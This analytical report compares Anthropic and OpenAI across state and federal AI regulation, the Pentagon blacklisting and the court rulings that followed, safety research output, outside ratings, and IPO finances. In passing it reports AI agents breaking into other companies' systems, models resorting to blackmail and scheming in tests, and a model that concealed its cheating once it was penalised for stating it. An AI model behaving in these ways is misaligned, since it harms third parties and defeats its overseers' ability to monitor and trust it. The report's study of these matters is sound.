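### Why OpenAI came to support regulation

OpenAI's position on state AI laws changed in stages. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, sought a way to avoid duplicate state rules in August 2025 and supported the rewritten RAISE Act that December. In May 2026 it joined Anthropic in endorsing Illinois's SB 315, which Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called the country's strictest AI law to date. SB 315 adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. A month later OpenAI proposed what it calls reverse federalism, in which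 Congress would write the states' rules into federal law and bar the states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, which would also give a federal centre a larger role in testing frontier models.

On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules for the few most capable labs, with independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which sets up a way to approve independent safety assessors, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed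 the change to a recent jump in capabilities.

By then OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress for similar things. This was upward convergence, since OpenAI had moved much further to get there, but imitation of Anthropic explains only part of it. OpenAI's shift in 2025 followed legislation: once California had its law, OpenAI gained from other states copying it instead of writing their own. Anthropic influenced this legislation through its framework and its lobbying, so some of its effect on OpenAI came through legislators.

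Events had more influence on the September statement. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, its staff were in revolt over political donations, and the public was turning against the industry. In NBC's exit poll on election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. Anthropic had asked for mandatory testing in June, before the attack, so it depended less on a scandal to reach the same view.

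The laws the two companies were willing to accept became lighter in 2025 and stricter in 2026. SB 1047 would have required audits, SB 53 left them out, and SB 315 restored them. On liability, the laws they accept are still lighter than SB 1047, Wiener's first bill. Anthropic once considered liability central, but neither company has since made it a condition of its support.

The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding than any of these laws. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to strengthen internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and create a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law. Because the president obtained all six signatures on the same day, they are not evidence of which companies would have taken these steps anyway.

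The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments, but gave Anthropic no such advice. Its panel included the head of a group that co-sponsored SB 1047. Its evidence ended on 3 June, so it does not reflect Lehane's later statement. That statement named no federal bill, only four state bills that had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them. OpenAI's support would matter much more for a federal bill, which needs 60 votes in the Senate, and would be a greater sacrifice if the bill allowed a regulator to delay OpenAI's next model.

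## Military contracts and limits on military use

The dispute that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic peaked in February 2026, when the company refused to let the American military use Claude for two purposes and the government retaliated within a day. By then Anthropic had been supplying defence agencies for about two years, and its main rivals had entered the same market.

### How the labs entered defence work

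In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, The Intercept reported, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In June Anthropic made exceptions to its policy so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google deleted a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

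Anthropic released Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. That July it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI had won an agreement with the same ceiling a month earlier, and Google and xAI won theirs in July, as Anthropic did. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy.

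OpenAI relaxed its policy first, so Anthropic may have been following a rival, but shared pressures explain the pattern at least as well, because all four companies were courting the same customer and hearing the same arguments about competition with China. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded over safety concerns, moved into classified work sooner than OpenAI. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI says it held back from classified work at first because its safeguards were not ready.

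### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to a military platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

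Amodei had a different reason for each refusal. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy, and did not think existing law prevented it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, because he thought current models were too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

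The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the Pentagon had a practical objection, since officers may not have time for a phone call during an attack, and the limit was less absolute than Anthropic's public statements suggested.

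Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for companies that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. He publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

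The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. The two sides still kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

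### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She also concluded that they did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same two limits were in force. It justified the designation with a four-page memorandum, and officials later discussed using Claude Mythos in sensitive work.

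The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks that the contract allowed. He did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

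Katsas cited Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Other frontier labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to them. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. If they are right, the ruling gives every lab that wants defence work a reason to weaken its limits.

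For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin ruled against Hegseth's wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

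### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of the sanctions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares both of Anthropic's red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also published some of the contract's wording, which is looser than the red lines.

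| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
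| Other decisions | No separate limit in the dispute | The AI may not take high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for people |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters and staff with security clearance |

The two companies' terms differ most on weapons. Anthropic's ban applies regardless of the law, while OpenAI's applies only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon writes many of those rules. OpenAI says the contract fixes them as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its limits. But the published weapons clause gives a date for only one of them, a 2023 directive that the contract cites on testing. The reference to "Department policy" has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

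The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller on surveillance. OpenAI's original wording banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clearer ban that covers the purchased data that worried Amodei. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the new text prohibits only intentional or deliberate surveillance. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and OpenAI's wording does not clearly cover such unintended collection.

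OpenAI has better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic does. It runs its models in the cloud, where it can operate and update its own classifiers, and its engineers work with the military. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring system, but the system cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read its results. The court's description of Claude Gov gives some support to OpenAI's claim that other labs have cut back their technical safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies.

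Anthropic had stricter rules but could not police them, while OpenAI has more control over how the Pentagon uses its models but leaves more of the rules to the government. OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would have to carry the model on board. This makes such use harder, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a drone while the connection lasted. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was attacking a competitor hours after losing the government's business, and OpenAI's enforcement measures are more substantial than the phrase suggests.

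It is still unclear why the Pentagon accepted red lines from OpenAI but punished Anthropic for them. OpenAI agreed to the phrase the Pentagon wanted, which The Decoder noted leaves a lot of latitude. But if Lin is right about the government's motive, the contracts explain only part of the difference in treatment, and Anthropic's public criticism also mattered. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

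### Claude in the Iran campaign

The Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report from late March that the military was using Claude to support the bombing of Iran. That use did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules. Amodei had listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, and the ban on autonomous weapons does not prevent Claude from helping people choose targets.

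Some critics have linked Claude to a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The *Post*'s report does not establish that link. The military could have used Claude elsewhere in the campaign but not for this target, and such a mistake could also come from outdated intelligence, human error or other software. Anthropic is poorly placed to settle the question because it cannot see the military's prompts, though the Pentagon could check its own records.

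Before the campaign, Amodei held that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. This deference makes it easier for Anthropic to work with the military but limits what its principles can achieve. Outside the two banned uses, the company has agreed to supply a model for lethal operations that it cannot observe and does not expect to judge case by case.

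### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's direct loss was small for a company of its size. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, or about $100 million a year. At Anthropic's May 2026 sales rate of $47 billion a year, $200 million is about a day and a half of revenue, though the company was smaller when it refused. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* says that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

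Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the sanctions could reduce revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He expected the company to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers if the sanctions stood. Rao had a reason to stress the damage, because Anthropic was asking for an urgent injunction. Lin granted one 17 days after Anthropic sued, which prevented some of the harm Rao had forecast.

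The dispute led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The dispute also brought in new users, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses". A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic lost up to $100 million a year in direct Pentagon business and an unknown amount from contractors, and risked losing several billion dollars.

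The risk Anthropic took is better evidence of its priorities than the eventual loss. When Amodei refused, he knew about both of Hegseth's threats, but not that a judge would intervene or that customers would rally to the company. He may have expected the Pentagon to back down, and a reputation for principle helps with recruiting. Even so, a company concerned only with profit would probably have taken terms like OpenAI's, and Hegseth told Amodei that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. The refusal is stronger evidence of a lasting difference than the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept its limits after an explicit threat and a rival accepted a looser contract the next day.

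The difference between Anthropic and its rivals is narrow, though. In 2023 OpenAI banned all military use, and by 2026 Anthropic, the most cautious supplier, allowed most military uses and was defending two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The limit on autonomous weapons may not last, because Amodei objects to them mainly because models are unreliable, and models are improving quickly. Better models would make mass surveillance easier and strengthen his objection to it, so the surveillance limit is the better long-term test of whether Anthropic will keep turning down business that its rivals accept.

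## Safety research and independent ratings

A frontier lab gives up far less by doing safety research than by defying the Pentagon, so a difference in research should be easier to keep up. Anthropic's founders also described the company as a research bet, so its choice of research problems is a natural place to look for a lasting difference.

### How many safety papers each lab publishes

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of safety research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research, a category that included work on bias and privacy. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a lab with two of a paper's four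 authors was credited with half a paper.

Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers of all kinds from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. Google DeepMind published the most safety papers, followed by Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Safety therefore made up a larger share of Anthropic's papers than of OpenAI's. Microsoft published about six times as many papers as Anthropic but fewer on safety. Across the five companies, 16% of papers were on safety, compared with 12% at the universities.

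*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used a narrower definition, counting only technical research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. It found 80 such papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and 19 were about interpretability. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers.

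A newer count suggests that Anthropic has lost its lead. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, gathered 86 posts by Anthropic, 59 by OpenAI and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications list, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023, and that someone who saw only Anthropic's and OpenAI's current output might rank them equally.

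That conclusion depends heavily on which web pages Finke searched. A commenter on Finke's post pointed out that the count had missed a separate blog where Anthropic's alignment researchers publish much of their work, and listed 15 missing items. Anthropic started that blog years after its main research page, so leaving it out could make the share of safety posts appear to fall even if it hadn't. For example, if 20 of Anthropic's latest 40 posts were about safety, adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share from 50% to 64%.

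### Why the counts mislead

The other studies had similar problems. Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 papers, which was too low because a fault in their code had excluded some. IAPS's web summary, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives that total. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic had more citations for safety research than any other institution, but they noted that their data omitted the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That version had 13,000 citations, while Anthropic's entire output had 8,127, so including it would have put OpenAI far ahead.

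Even a complete list of a lab's publications would be a poor guide to how it divides its effort. Labs rarely publish research that makes frontier models more capable, as another reader told Finke, so safety can make up a much larger share of their publications than of their work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific problems, which makes its safety share look low compared with that of a lab that only builds language models. Labs also withhold some safety research because explaining how a model resists attacks can help attackers.

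A lab's spending on safety staff and computing power would be a better measure, but Anthropic dropped the part of METR's study that would have covered its computing power.

The topics of the papers are more informative than their number, because some safety research is also commercially valuable. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more useful, so any company selling a chatbot would fund it. For each topic, Delaney and colleagues asked whether the research would help a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or improve its products. They thought few customers would notice progress in interpretability, though it might impress job applicants, and suggested that Anthropic's focus on it might come from the company's values and history.

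They also expected companies to do little work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. Only one of the 80 papers was on this topic. Anthropic has since published several such studies, which is some evidence that its research agenda goes beyond its commercial interests.

All the labs seem to neglect research that could embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities. Six company papers covered how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Strauss and colleagues singled out Anthropic's work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a notable exception.

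### What each lab studies

Anthropic has put much of its recent effort into finding hidden faults in models. In a 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal of building interpretability tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". That March, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not inspect the model's internal workings or its training data, failed. Anthropic then built AI agents to run similar audits and released an auditing tool, Petri.

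OpenAI has focused more on whether people can read a model's reasoning. Its researchers reported in March 2025 that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to be cautious about training models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally done some of this with released models, and said it had found no clear evidence that their reasoning had become harder to monitor.

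OpenAI also researches deception by AI models. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a new kind of training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The researchers warned that part of the improvement might come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Google DeepMind set out its programme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper concentrates on deliberate misuse and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. To counter misalignment, DeepMind plans to use better training and supervision to make the model behave as intended, and monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if that fails. The plan combines methods that all three labs study, and interpretability has a supporting role.

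Several of these topics have moved from one lab to another:

| Topic | Early work | Later work at other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Anthropic, from 2021 |
| Training on written principles | Anthropic, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
| Whether a model's written reasoning is honest | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Breaking down a language model's activity into recognisable concepts | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 |
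| Using AI to do alignment research | OpenAI, by 2023 | Anthropic, from 2024 |

The fourth row, on breaking down a model's activity, best supports Amodei's claim that rivals copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work using the same technique, sparse autoencoders, within about nine months of Anthropic's first major paper on it. Imitation is more likely here than with a broad subject such as testing, which any lab might take up for its own reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on the technique in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks, so it was not copying Anthropic merely for appearances.

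But the field that Amodei used as his example predates Anthropic. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had studied the insides of neural networks at Google and then at OpenAI. Amodei helped write the 2017 paper on human feedback while at OpenAI. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he said he would work on automating alignment research, which had been the central aim of his old superalignment team. Much of what looks like one company influencing another is the work of a small group of researchers who changed employers.

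A distinctive research programme may also fail to make anyone safer. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A lab that finds a dangerous goal in its model still has to remove it or decide not to use the model. The institute advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

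In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards for the other, so the tests measured how the models behaved with less filtering than ordinary users get. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and its general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

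OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. Results were mixed on tests of scheming, in which a model has a chance to deceive people in pursuit of a goal, and each company had a model among the best performers.

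Anthropic put the models in simulated situations where they could do harm, such as helping a user plan an attack or sabotaging a task. It found o3 better behaved than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than the Claude models to help with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users to a worrying degree, and models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in contrived scenarios.

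On several tests, OpenAI's o3 differed more from the company's own GPT-4o than from Claude, so the models did not divide neatly into careful ones from Anthropic and careless ones from OpenAI. The two companies' models differed most clearly in how they handled uncertain facts. That may reflect a choice about what users want, since a model that declines to answer makes fewer mistakes but is also less useful.

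Neither set of results is a fair comparison, because each lab chose its own tests and knew its own models better. A lab may also have trained its models with those tests in mind, which would give them an advantage. Anthropic's praise for o3 is therefore more believable, because o3 did better than Anthropic's best model on Anthropic's own tests. When Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models that October, its new Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

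The exercise is better evidence that these two labs differ from the rest of the industry than that they differ from each other. Both gave a direct competitor the chance to publish embarrassing findings about them and also published some about themselves. But all the models tested are now old, and agents from both companies broke into outside systems in 2026, so the 2025 results are little evidence of which lab's current models are safer.

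### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The leading three companies have scored as follows:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI | Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
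| 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Anthropic has ranked first in every edition of the index. Between 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI more than halved the gap by raising its own score, which would be upward convergence if the index measures safety consistently. But both companies' scores jumped between the first two editions, when the institute also changed its indicators and panel, so some of the improvement probably comes from the change in method. The editions since July 2025 are easier to compare, and over that year Anthropic gained 0.02, OpenAI 0.18 and Google DeepMind 0.25.

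OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, from just above the 2.3 needed for a C+ to just below it. The grade still appears as a C+ in one passage of the institute's report. Such a small change could easily be noise. Suppose four reviewers grade each of the six areas the index covers. If one reviewer lowers one grade by one step (0.3), the company's overall score falls by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.013. Three such changes would more than account for the drop. It would take about 30, all in the same direction, to erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

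Anthropic's score barely changed in the first half of 2026, although in February the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. Improvements in other areas may have offset the loss, but an index that averages so many practices can also hide a large change in one of them.

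### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

The July 2026 grades for each area make the lead easier to interpret:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

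When the letter grades are converted back into numbers, governance and information sharing account for about 60% of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI scored slightly higher on risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and used more outside testers. The two companies received the same poor grade on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's founders cared about this danger most. The reviewers found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit strategy for it, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

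The index therefore suggests that Anthropic is better governed and more open than OpenAI, but hardly better prepared for the most powerful systems. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety area, and each area counts for a sixth of the total score. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, this research would make up about 4% of a lab's score.

### Weaknesses of the index

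The reviewers use their own judgement at almost every step. They receive a file of evidence on each company, decide how much weight to give each indicator and award a grade for the whole area. Not every reviewer grades every area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. In July 2026 the panel had seven members, one of them new, and the institute had added two indicators to the previous 35. Anthropic drew criticism on one of the new indicators, which covers military use, despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

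The index relies mostly on public evidence, and companies decide what to publish. The institute admits that it cannot verify their claims and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. A company with excellent security but no published account of it may score below one with mediocre security and a long report. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI did not return in 2026. Anthropic publishes a great deal, so this method probably overrates it relative to a more secretive lab, though openness itself has some value because it lets outsiders find mistakes.

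### Whether other ratings agree

SaferAI's July 2025 scores for safety frameworks ranked the three labs in the same order as the index did that month, with Anthropic only just ahead of OpenAI. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the ratings were independent, because the institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and uses some of the same evidence. It also relies on another rating project, AI Lab Watch, to track the labs' research. Ratings that share material tend to agree even when the material is misleading.

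Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more independent check, though it measures companies' openness about how they build and distribute their models, not safety. It awards up to 100 points for disclosing information on topics including training data, labour and computing power. In October 2023 Anthropic scored 36, behind OpenAI with 48 and Google with 40. In May 2024 Anthropic scored 51, OpenAI 49 and Google 47.

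That change happened partly because in 2024 the Stanford researchers asked companies to submit information instead of searching for it themselves. But the 2023 result counts against the idea that Anthropic was more open from the start. A month after publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was telling the public less than OpenAI about how it had made its model.

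## Revenue, investors and the 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic had to disclose much more about itself when it decided to sell shares to the public. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors. The prospectus showed that Anthropic had much the same costs, suppliers and need for growth as OpenAI.

### Sales and computing bills

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of $4.6 billion for Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

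OpenAI expected to finish 2025 with annualized revenue of $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Unnamed people put it at about $40 billion in August 2026. By those figures, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. But OpenAI was also growing fast, and thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled to compete with it in the third quarter, so the two may have been close by the autumn.

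Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, taken mostly because notes it had issued to investors had become more valuable. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, so its ordinary business made money by that measure.

Anthropic has promised a great deal of future revenue to its suppliers. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips rented from smaller providers. The *Journal* put its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, while thezvi estimates all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly, the lower figure comes to $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic cannot cancel most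 of these contracts, so it would still owe the money if it slowed down. OpenAI had committed even more, about $1.4 trillion, by the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic also share investors. Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main early backers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Both had already invested in OpenAI. Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. This is the coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, and both companies face it because every frontier lab needs chips and only a few companies can supply them.

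Anthropic tried to limit what investors could demand. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that no venture capital firm owns more than 2% of the company, and that Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep them below that level. Google and Amazon hold shares with no general voting rights, but a company that supplies a lab's computers has influence even without votes. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, had no vote there in 2023 and still helped to defeat the board.

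### Business customers and advertising

Anthropic differs from OpenAI in who buys its products. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI had 800 million monthly users and Anthropic had 20 million, but that Anthropic had reached more large businesses. Amodei attributes the company's commercial success to its values. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argues that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities.

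He may be right about what businesses want, but Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to pursue them anyway. It held back its chatbot in 2022, and ChatGPT then took the consumer market. A company with no interest in AI risk would also have looked for customers its larger rival had not yet won. Choosing business customers is therefore weak evidence of unusual values. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is stronger evidence, because it meant turning a customer away.

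A lab that businesses pay for finished work has less reason to keep people chatting than one that sells their attention to advertisers, but at least as much reason to release models quickly. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic wrote that new models drive its customers' usage and its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the ...". In 2022, Anthropic had thought it could do frontier research without releasing anything.

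Advertising is an even weaker test. OpenAI was developing ads for ChatGPT in late 2025 but paused the work that December to focus on improving the chatbot. If ads earned each company $10 per user a year, OpenAI would make $8 billion from its 2025 audience and Anthropic would make $200 million from its own, about one day of Anthropic's recent sales. Anthropic would therefore give up very little revenue by keeping ads out of Claude, whatever its reasons.

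Anthropic's use of computing power is more direct evidence of its priorities. In September it disclosed that safety work had used roughly 6% of its research computing power during one week in July, Wang and Soni report. The earlier calculation assumes that computing power grows fivefold a year, so giving up 6% puts a lab about 14 days behind, which is a tolerable delay. The share is much smaller than the 20% OpenAI once promised its superalignment team, though OpenAI defined its share differently and did not deliver it. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety. Until rivals publish similar figures, nobody can say whether 6% is unusually high.

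### The listing of 19 November

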